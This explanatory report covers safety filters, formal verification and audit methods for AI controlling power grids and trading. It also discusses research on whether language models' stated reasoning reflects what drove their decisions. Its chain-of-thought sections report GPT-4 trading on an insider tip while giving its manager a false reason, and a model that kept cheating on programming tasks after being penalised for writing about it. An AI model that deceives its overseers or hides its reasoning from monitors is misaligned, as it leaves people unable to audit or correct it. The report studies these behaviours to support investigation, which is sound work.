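Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a filter that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would carry too much power. A loading of 1 means that a line is at its thermal limit. In 20 runs on a small simulated grid, Malik forced a line out of service and measured how long each controller kept the grid running, up to 200 steps:

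| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned controller with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

In the two-level controller, a learned upper layer chooses from a short list of switching actions, and a lower layer tests the choice before carrying it out. The controller needed this filter only about once every four runs.

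The filter helped, but the average peak loading was still above 1 in the middle row, even though Malik describes the limit as hard. A likely reason is that losing a line can overload the others before the controller acts. The filter can then block actions that would worsen the overload, but it can't undo it. On a larger grid, all the controllers survived 200 steps, and the filter alone did slightly worse than no filter, with a peak loading of 0.91 against 0.88.

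These numbers deserve caution because the paper is a single-author preprint that still contains placeholder text for figures and contradicts itself on what the filter does with a blocked action. In the main text, the filter searches for the permitted action that changes the fewest controls, but in the appendix it does nothing. An investigator would need to know which happened, so the check record has to include both the rejection and any action that replaced the blocked one.

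### Protection that doesn't depend on the filter

Chemical plants and refineries have long relied on several independent protection layers, following the industrial safety standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. The ordinary control system keeps the process in its normal range. If the control system fails, an alarm gives staff time to act. If they don't, a separate safety system shuts the process down. If that fails, a mechanical relief valve may still open.

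The standards rate automatic safety systems by how often they fail when needed. A system at safety integrity level 1 may fail between one time in 10 and one in 100, and one at level 2 between one in 100 and one in 1,000. If two layers each fail one time in 100 for unrelated reasons, both fail together about one time in 10,000:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

This sum is valid only if the layers are independent. If the feeder's safety filter and its over-voltage relay both read the same voltage sensor, a single stuck sensor disables both. The relay therefore needs its own sensor, logic and means of disconnecting the line. It also needs its own log, because a fault in the filter could corrupt both the filter's decision and its record of that decision.

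Government security agencies have applied similar thinking to AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, representing seven countries in total, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because the models can be unreliable and invent information. They place predictive machine learning mostly close to the equipment and language models mostly in the business systems further away.

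The guidance also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Operators should set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. They should also log the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of human users and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell which actions the AI took.

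CISA encourages operators to explore tools that explain a model's decisions, but calls it an open question whether these would be adequate for operational technology. Fallbacks and thresholds don't need such tools. The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for how reliable a fallback has to be.

### Proving a limit before installation

A safety filter tests one command at a time. Formal verification of a neural network tries to prove that a whole range of inputs can never produce a forbidden output. For the feeder controller, a utility might want to prove this:

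If the near-end reading is between 1.04 and 1.05 and the other nine readings are anywhere in their normal ranges, the controller never raises the voltage.

Testing can't establish this because there are far too many combinations to try. A verification tool calculates the lowest and highest values each unit in the network can produce. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 3x − y), with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. Its lowest value is 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 and its highest is 3 × 2 − 0 = 6. The tool uses these bounds to calculate bounds for the next layer, and continues until it has bounds on the command. If the upper bound on the command is zero or less, the tool has proved the property.

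Bounds obtained in this way can be too loose. If two units both pass on the same number x, between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the answer is always 0. A tool that uses only the bounds gets a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5, and splitting it into 100 equal pieces narrows it to between −0.01 and 0.01. But splitting each of ten readings into 100 pieces gives 10²⁰ cases. Better tools track how the units depend on the inputs and split only where they need to.

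If the property is false, a good tool can often find a counterexample, a set of readings for which the controller would raise the voltage. An engineer can replay those readings and correct the controller before anyone installs it.

Researchers compare these tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main part of the competition. It proved the property in 1,493 of them and found a counterexample in 1,082.

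A year later, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 3,618 questions, about networks ranging from about 100 weights to 138 million. These are the sizes the tools attempted, and a large network doesn't imply a strong guarantee. For example, the largest network recognises images, and some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change.

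Networks closer to the feeder controller in size are more relevant:

| Networks in the 2026 competition | Weights | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right for a range of positions and speeds |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system never leaves its safe range |
| Power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Predicted grid settings stay close to physical limits |
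| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label |

The feeder controller has 4,929 weights and constants and ten inputs, which puts it within this range of sizes. But a proof about a single command doesn't show that the voltage stays in range all day, because each command changes the next readings. The safety certificate questions account for this with a model of the equipment built into the network, so the proof also depends on how accurate that model is.

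The power flow networks predict how to run generators to meet demand. The tools vary the demand slightly and test whether the predictions could break limits on voltage, generation or the power in each line, or fail to balance supply and demand. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the predictions don't always meet these constraints exactly, so the tools check whether the worst violation is small enough to tolerate.

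Verification is far from covering a language model agent. Llama 3.1 70B uses attention, as the vision transformers do, but it has roughly 900,000 times as many weights as the larger of them. The bigger obstacle may be deciding what to prove, because the fund can't define a range that contains every misleading news article the way a utility can define a range for a voltage.

The verification tools can be wrong too. In the 2025 competition, under the strictest test, three of the seven tools had a total of 62 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Fifty-five of these came from a tool that relies on sampling and isn't claimed to give proofs. Some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. A utility could guard against rounding differences by proving a slightly stricter limit than it needs.

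Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, wrote Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, over two months under the direction of two researchers. Good competition results are some reassurance, but an inspector would want more. Kaulen and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output their proofs, so that a separate, simpler program can check them.

Proofs and runtime filters complement each other because a proof covers every input in a stated range and a filter still works outside that range. Al-Refai and colleagues found little integration of the two in any of the four engineering fields they surveyed, including power systems.

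### Purposes that no limit captures

Placing orders with the intent to cancel them is illegal because of that intent, even if each order is within every limit on size, price and position. A firm could limit how many orders a program cancels within a second, but honest traders who quote prices all day also cancel most of their orders as the market moves, so a limit strict enough to stop the manipulation would also block them.

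Regulators therefore rely on human review here rather than automatic blocking. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists supervisory reviews for potentially manipulative patterns as an effective practice for firms. A computer can flag a pattern and a person then decides what it means, while the size limits still cap the damage. If an AI agent placed the orders, though, the reviewer has to judge the purpose of a system that may not have one in the usual sense.

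The fund's instruction to "keep risk low" is also hard to write as a limit. The fund can cap its holding in each company and its daily trading, but an agent could respect every cap and still buy 20 stocks that would all fall if interest rates rose. The managers could add a limit on that risk after they notice it, but the original instruction covered risks they hadn't thought of.

### Wrong limits, bad readings and harmful blocks

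A limit may be too loose, or it may only produce a warning. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and created an order for $444 billion by mistake. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program that sold $1.4 billion in pieces before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without reading them all. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024 and criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

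Staff can't tell from a check record that a limit is wrong, because every order passes, but the record makes the mistake easier to repair. If version 4 of the fund's rule had set the limit at $2,500,000 by accident, staff could find and retest every order that passed under it. A firm can also send deliberately bad orders through a test copy of the gate to see whether it stops them. FINRA says the chief executive's annual certification is based on periodic testing of the controls.

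Bad readings are more dangerous because the filter may approve a harmful command. Suppose the voltage sensor on the feeder is stuck at 1.03 when the true value is 1.05. The filter permits a rise of 0.01, the line goes to 1.06, and the record shows a pass. The allowance for error doesn't cover a sensor that is off by 0.02, but comparison with a second sensor would reveal the error. The filter does protect against other faults. If a stuck temperature sensor leads the controller to propose a large rise, the filter still blocks it because the filter depends only on the voltages.

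Blocking an action can itself do harm. If the fund's agent buys shares and plans to sell related ones to offset the risk, a daily limit may stop the sale and leave the fund more exposed than before. The EU rules let a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances, after the risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The record then includes a human decision and the name of the person who made it. The fund could also exempt orders that reduce its risk, if it can define them precisely enough for the gate to detect them.

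On the feeder, there may be no permitted action. Suppose heavy demand pulls the voltage at the far end down to 0.94 while rooftop solar panels hold the near end at 1.05. The transformer raises or lowers the voltage at both ends together. They are 0.11 apart, and the permitted range is only 0.10 wide, so every setting breaks a limit somewhere. The filter's optimisation problem has no solution, and the utility has to decide in advance what the filter should do in this case. It could leave the transformer alone, choose the setting that makes the worst violation as small as possible, or hand control to an operator. Under the second rule, it would raise the voltage by 0.005, which puts the near end at 1.055 and the far end at 0.945, each 0.005 outside the range.

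## Do a model's stated reasons match what produced its decision?

A model's stated reasons often match only part of what produced its decision. The reasoning a language model writes before it acts can affect what it does, and sometimes reveals influences that nobody would have guessed, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But when researchers know what changed a model's answer, they often find that its reasoning doesn't mention it. Among 12 open models tested in 2026, the reasoning acknowledged the real influence in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, and one model's score changed by 30 points when a different method judged the same texts. Researchers have rarely run such tests on agents that trade or control a grid.

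### Testing the reason for one sale

In the invented share sale, the agent wrote that the lawsuit made the stock too risky to hold. Suppose another of that morning's articles quoted an analyst who rated the stock "sell", and the agent's reasoning never mentioned the rating. An investigator with the full replay record could change one thing at a time and run the agent 100 times for each version, with different random seeds:

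| Change | Sales in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Remove the article about the lawsuit | 84 |
| Remove the analyst's rating from the other article | 31 |
| Delete the sentence about the lawsuit from the agent's reasoning | 86 |
| Rewrite that sentence to say that a court has dismissed the lawsuit | 85 |

A drop from 88 to 84 could easily be chance, unlike a drop to 31. In this made-up result, the rating mattered a great deal and the lawsuit hardly at all, so citing the lawsuit as the reason was a post-hoc narrative.

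The investigator edits the saved reasoning and has the model continue from there until it produces an order. Customers of a provider that withholds the raw reasoning can't do this.

These tests can mislead when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. If the lawsuit and the rating would each have triggered a sale on its own, removing either one would leave the count near 88, and the investigator might wrongly dismiss both. Removing them together would show that they mattered.

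To measure how a model behaves in general, researchers plant an influence themselves, usually a hint about the answer. The fund could take 100 saved mornings on which its agent kept its shares, add a "sell" rating to the news, and run the agent again. Suppose the agent now sells on 40 of those mornings, and its reasoning mentions the rating on 12 of them:

acknowledgement rate = 12 / 40 = 30%

The 60 mornings on which the agent still kept its shares don't count, because the rating didn't change the decision.

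### The first tests, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied widely by task.

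Developers have since trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. They use reinforcement learning, which typically rewards the model for a correct final answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested two such models by planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

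### Twelve open models and six hints

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended Anthropic's test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the model's reasoning and judged whether that reasoning relied on the hint rather than just mentioning it. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

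Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three other language models. The two methods gave very different results for some hints:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
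| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic marking system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint moved the target answer to the first position and added no text, so Young left it out of this comparison.

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. One likely reason is that a phrase search counts any reasoning that repeats the professor's opinion, even if the model then gives a different justification. Similarly, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% under the first method, which placed it seventh of the 12 models, and 98.9% under the second, which placed it first. No person labelled the texts to check which method was more accurate.

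Comparing rates between studies is even less reliable. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient or the model had changed. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since each model answered each version of a question only once. In those cases, the test would count the missing mention of the hint as an omission even though the hint hadn't caused the change. This would distort the rate for the earlier-conversation hint the most, because answers changed in only 650 of almost 6,000 attempts with that hint.

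Even so, the low rate for that hint is a concern for trading, because an agent that keeps notes from day to day constantly reads its own earlier decisions. If it holds a stock partly because it decided to hold it yesterday, it may list only today's news in its reasoning.

Larger models weren't reliably better. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, which each have 32 billion weights, scored 81.0% and 56.3%. A fund therefore can't infer a model's score from its size and would have to test the model it uses.

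### What the reasoning contains and the answer leaves out

A fund's manager is more likely to read the agent's short report than its full chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models had given the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
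| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case. The words appeared in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers.

The search probably overstates the gap. The word lists included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. A short answer also leaves most things out, so an omission isn't necessarily an attempt to hide something. But a manager who saw only the answers would still have missed many of the influences that appeared in the reasoning.

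In an earlier trading test, a model went further and gave a false reason. In 2023, Apollo Research, a UK organisation that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. The model was under pressure to improve its results when it received a tip about an unannounced merger. Although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, it traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of runs. It discussed the tip in its private reasoning but usually gave its manager another reason for the trade, such as market conditions.

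In 2025, Apollo's researchers reused the scenario with Llama 3.3 70B, which, like GPT-4, produced responses that concealed the insider trading. The scenario has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen it in training, and good behaviour in it would now be weak evidence. The disagreement between the two texts is useful to an investigator, because a firm that saves only the report to the manager would have no sign that anything was wrong.

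### Reasoning steps that don't affect the answer

Reasoning can also contain sentences that have no effect. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. They call the share of deletions that changed the answer "necessity". The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Judging whether a review is positive | School mathematics |
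|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative if single steps rarely matter and the model does about as well without writing any steps. On mathematics, Kimi-K2.5 met only the first condition. Deleting any one step almost never changed its answer, but it solved 96% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 2% when it answered directly.

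"Decorative" may be too harsh for some of these results, because many questions were easy. A review that calls a film slow, dull and badly acted gives three reasons for the same verdict, so if one is deleted, the other two still support it. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, necessity for Claude Opus was 35%, compared with 3% for reviews with a single clue. Decisions to sell a stock often involve conflicting evidence too, so the agent's individual reasons may matter more than the table suggests.

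When Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but the necessity of those steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A fund that added this instruction to its agent might get a longer log without better evidence of how the agent made its decisions.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Basu and Chakraborty credit reinforcement learning for the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but their evidence is limited. They put Grok-4 in the group without this training because of how it behaved, which makes the argument partly circular, and xAI hasn't said how it trained the model's reasoning mode. Nemotron-Ultra, another model in that group, scored 88.7% on mathematics. OpenAI also doesn't give customers o4-mini's raw reasoning, so the deleted sentences presumably came from the explanation in its visible answer.

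Other results suggest that reinforcement learning does not reliably make a model's stated reasons more faithful. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 experiment by Han and colleagues in which rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. Young's 12 models all had some reinforcement learning, but their faithfulness rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Anthropic found in 2025 that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

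These findings are compatible if training affects a model's use of its written steps differently from its disclosure of hints. A model rewarded for right answers can learn to use those steps because working through a problem helps, but it gets no extra reward for mentioning a hint. Its answer could therefore depend on nearly every sentence it writes while the text omits what prompted the reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty found that models with high necessity were also more easily swayed by users' suggestions, so high necessity makes a model's reasoning informative but doesn't protect the model from bad influences.

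### Is an omission the same as a false reason?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with false ones, because any readable account of a model's computation has to leave most of it out. When they ran the test on three small models, at least 80% of the cases were classed as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had influenced those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

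In the share sale, the analyst's "sell" rating might lead the agent to write at length about the lawsuit, and that paragraph might then lead it to sell. The lawsuit would then be part of the cause. Zaman and Srivastava report evidence of such indirect effects. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a whole, but an investigator still couldn't tell from the text whether the rating influenced the sale, because the text doesn't mention the rating.

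They also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. If a fraction p of a model's reasoning texts mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k texts does is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is about 81%. For the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% with 16 attempts, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in data tags or visual marks.

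Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that much of the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. The rise alone is weak evidence for this, because the chance increases with more attempts whenever p is above zero. There is better evidence for the practical lesson that an investigator should rerun the agent several times and read all the reasoning, because an influence missing from the original text may appear in another. Rerunning is more likely to reveal the influence of an expert's opinion than that of a hidden tag.

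The choice of cases matters too. Suppose researchers change a number in a model's working on 100 sums and check whether the answer changes as it should:

| Original answer | Sums | Answer changed correctly | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Wrong | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 82 | 82% |

A study that counted only the sums the model originally got right would report a score of 90% instead of 82%. Pan and Pan (2026) found that a similar selection added 7.4 percentage points on 1,000 arithmetic tasks (*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*). Investigations usually begin with a bad decision, so a score based only on correct answers may be too optimistic for them.

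*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) found only a weak or inconsistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. It found a consistent link with uncertainty, meaning that the model gave less weight to its chosen answer. If that holds for trading, an agent's stated reasons deserve the most suspicion when it was nearly undecided between selling and holding.

No single faithfulness score would settle these disputes. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do better on one test that alters the reasoning, then measured them on other tests of the same type. Scores on the other tests improved in only 96 of 144 comparisons. Measurements inside the model don't remove the problem either. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*,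 Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the concepts driving an answer didn't always appear in the reasoning.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

METR argued in August 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative even if it fails the hint test. Someone watching an agent for misconduct needs enough information to notice it, not a complete account of the agent's computation. Researchers call a chain of thought that provides this information "monitorable". When METR repeated the hint test with hints that took some work to use, the models almost always wrote that work down.

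A model's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can do one after another before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. An agent can follow an analyst's "sell" rating without writing anything about it. But to work out how a rise in interest rates would affect each of the fund's 12 holdings, add up the losses and choose which shares to sell, it will probably need to write the numbers down. An investigator can then check those numbers, change one and see whether the sell order changes.

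Kimi-K2.5's results support part of this argument, since the model could barely solve a mathematics problem without writing out steps. But few of the individual steps mattered, which limits the argument. Other researchers have shown that models can encode information in text that looks ordinary to a human reader. A simple way to test whether the agent needs its reasoning is to make it decide without any. If it makes the same trades, its written reasoning is weaker evidence of what produced them.

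Training can also remove this evidence from a model's chain of thought. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model stopped writing about cheating but often still cheated. A developer who trains an agent to write reasons that please compliance staff could unintentionally cause the same problem.

### What researchers have tested in trading

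Most studies of trading agents show that reasoning affects behaviour, but not that it accurately describes what caused a decision. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports an example from a simulated market whose traders all ran on Qwen3-14B, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Speculative bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. The reasoning text clearly changed what the traders did, but the comparison doesn't test whether any trader's stated reason was accurate.

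*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that agents whose plans mentioned buying were significantly more likely to buy next, and calls the text a "primary, causal driver" of their trading. But the evidence is a regression that can't rule out that something else, such as a news story, produced both the plan and the order.

*Fin-Bias* (2026) is closer to the test of the invented share sale. It removes the investment rating from analysts' reports or replaces it with a fake one, then asks a model for its own rating. In one published example, a Llama 3 model followed the analyst's rating and its reasoning reflected this, but it reached a different conclusion when the rating was removed. A single example can't show how often a model follows a rating without mentioning it. For models that imitate individual investors, *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) proposes removing the evidence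 an explanation cites and checking whether the predicted trade changes.

*The Price of Thought* (2026) varied only how much the models reasoned, keeping the information, instructions and portfolio rules fixed. The models picked different stocks at different reasoning settings, but more reasoning didn't reproducibly improve returns after costs. If the fund's agent would have picked another stock at a different setting, the setting is part of the explanation for the trade, though the agent is unlikely to mention it.

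Each of a model's stated reasons can also be accurate while together they miss the main risk. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro divide a simulated portfolio among 51 US stocks over 40 hourly decisions. The models justified holdings company by company, including large positions in stocks that tend to rise and fall together. Separate risk software then cut those positions. A reviewer who checked each reason against the company's news might find nothing wrong, because the risk came from holding those stocks together. In other runs, Xue had models return only the size of each holding, which shows that models can produce a portfolio without writing reasons.

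None of these studies measures how often a trading agent's reasoning includes the real cause of an order, so the rates for multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to what the fund should expect.

### Explanations requested afterwards

The feeder controller gives no reasons for its commands, so a utility might add a language model to explain them to operators. The language model would receive the readings and the command but not the controller's internal computations, so its explanation would only be a guess.

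*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this arrangement on a simulated agent that adjusts power generation to follow German electricity demand. At each step, a language model wrote one sentence explaining the agent's action. The researchers selected steps where the agent moved generation in the wrong direction even though its own planning software rated an opposite action as better. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini justified the wrong action in 80% to 95% of these cases.

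Raval and colleagues tested each model on only 20 cases, and the models were old by 2026. They also asked why the agent had chosen the action, which implies that there was a good reason, and told the model not to focus on the mathematics. They therefore regard the rates as upper bounds. A utility could instead ask whether the action was consistent with the readings, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

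In another test, they fed the agent false demand readings, and none of the 30 explanations written during that period suggested that the readings might be wrong. Similarly, if the feeder's temperature sensor were stuck at a winter value, an explainer might tell the operator that the controller was preparing for a cold evening. That might correctly describe the controller's behaviour, but it would make the fault harder to notice. *Grid-Agent* (2025), which describes a language model system for controlling power grids, presents clear step-by-step explanations as important for operators' confidence and regulatory compliance. Explanations that sound equally confident when the data is wrong could give operators confidence they shouldn't have.

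An agent explaining the sale a week later, in a new session, has no memory of its decision beyond the records somebody gives it. It would read the log and write a plausible explanation, as any other reader could.

Asking for an explanation during a rerun can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave models choices between risky options and asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a full mathematical argument. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose in much the same way in all three cases, but the choices of two other reasoning models changed significantly when they had to give a mathematical argument. An investigator should therefore rerun the agent with its original instructions first, and ask for explanations in separate runs.

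### Using stated reasons in an investigation

Stated reasons are useful for deciding what to test. The sentence about the lawsuit points to the article an investigator should remove first, and reasoning from repeated runs may point to others. The reasoning is also good evidence of what the agent had read. If it quotes a tip about an unannounced merger before the order goes out, the tip had reached the agent by then, whether or not it caused the trade.

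A firm can also act on an incriminating statement before anyone has proved what caused the trade. If an agent writes that it will hide a tip from its manager, the firm should suspend the agent and investigate. If the alarm is false, the firm might miss a few trades.

An improper influence can affect an agent's decision even if its stated reasoning never mentions it. Suppose a broker's agent could see a large customer order and bought the same shares just before it. Reasoning that mentions only the company's earnings doesn't show that the order had no influence. The broker would have to rerun the decision with the order hidden or, better, prevent the agent from seeing such orders at all.

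The firm should store the reasoning written before the order separately from any later explanation, and timestamp both, because text written after the sale can't have caused it. For the invented sale, a careful finding would be: "The agent wrote that it sold because of the lawsuit. It sold in 88 of 100 reruns, in 84 of 100 without the lawsuit article, and in 31 of 100 without the analyst's rating." If the firm couldn't do the reruns, it could honestly report only the first sentence of that finding.

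## Can a model's internal computation be explained in terms a person can check?

An engineer can work out an exact formula for one decision by a small learned controller and check it with a calculator. Researchers can trace parts of the computation behind a single word of a large language model's output. In 2025 this took hours for each short prompt and gave researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Financial firms use quicker methods that score how much each input contributed to a decision, but two standard versions of the score can give different results for the same decision.

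### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Removing one news article and rerunning the agent measures the effect of that article alone. Feature attribution gives every input a score, and the scores are supposed to add up to the whole decision. *Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025) describes two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, that lenders can use to justify loan decisions and banks can use to interpret fraud alerts. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for inputs close to the recorded ones. SHAP uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players.

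To calculate Shapley values, imagine revealing a model's inputs one at a time. Write v(S) for the output one would expect knowing only the inputs in the set S. Each newly revealed input moves this expectation up or down, and its Shapley value is the average movement over every possible order:

value of input i = average over all orders of [v(inputs before i, plus i) − v(inputs before i)]

The difficulty is in the word "expect". Suppose a model has two inputs, the second always an exact copy of the first, and it returns the first. Both inputs are 10 today, so the output is 10. The average output is 0.

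The interventional version fills in an unknown input with typical values, ignoring its relationship to the known inputs. If only input 2 is known, input 1 could take any of its typical values, so the expected output stays at 0. The conditional version takes that relationship into account. If input 2 is 10, input 1 must also be 10, so the expected output is 10.

| Order of revealing | Interventional credit (input 1, input 2) | Conditional credit (input 1, input 2) |
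|---|---|---|
| Input 1, then input 2 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Input 2, then input 1 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Average | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Both columns are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the interventional version suits debugging and questions about mechanism, while the conditional version measures how well an input predicts the output. The two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

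Market signals are rarely independent. Suppose the fund scores shares with a small model that receives a company's share price in both London and New York but uses only the London price. The interventional version would give the New York price no credit, which correctly suggests that the score won't change if the New York feed fails. The conditional version would give it about half the credit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows the same effect in a linear model, where an input the model ignores gets as much credit as a correlated input it uses.

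The conditional version can still be useful to a compliance officer. Suppose a broker's model isn't supposed to use a customer's pending order, but one of its permitted signals nearly duplicates that order. The interventional score for the order would be zero, so the officer might clear the model. The conditional score would be high, giving the officer a reason to look for a leak. It would also be high if the same public news had influenced both the customer's order and the model's output, so the score alone wouldn't prove anything improper.

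Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the conditional version confuses association with causation, and they favoured the interventional version. But that version tests the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a London price of 0 with a New York price of 10. A neural network's output can be almost arbitrary for inputs unlike any in its training data.

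Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that Shapley values can be applied to a model in many ways, with very different results. They describe this variety as "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless", referring to a proof supporters often cite that only Shapley values satisfy certain reasonable rules. A firm that reports attribution scores should therefore say which version it used. Wilson cites research suggesting that AI providers may choose whichever explanation method hides a bias or wins a regulator's approval.

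### Why a score may not predict what the model would do

An investigator usually wants to know what would have happened if an input had been different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the scores from a large class of methods can be useless for this. Their result has four main conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference inputs.
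- The method is linear, meaning that if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get alone.
- The model belongs to a family flexible enough to bend in different places, as ordinary neural networks can.
- The reference inputs include values outside the range the investigator is asking about.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, both meet the first two conditions. A simple case shows why this causes trouble. Suppose the recorded temperature is 20°C and the reference is 0°C. With the other readings held fixed, two versions of the feeder controller respond to temperature as follows.

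| Temperature | Version A raises the voltage by | Version B raises the voltage by |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 0 | 0 |
| 15°C | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 20°C | 0.02 | 0.02 |
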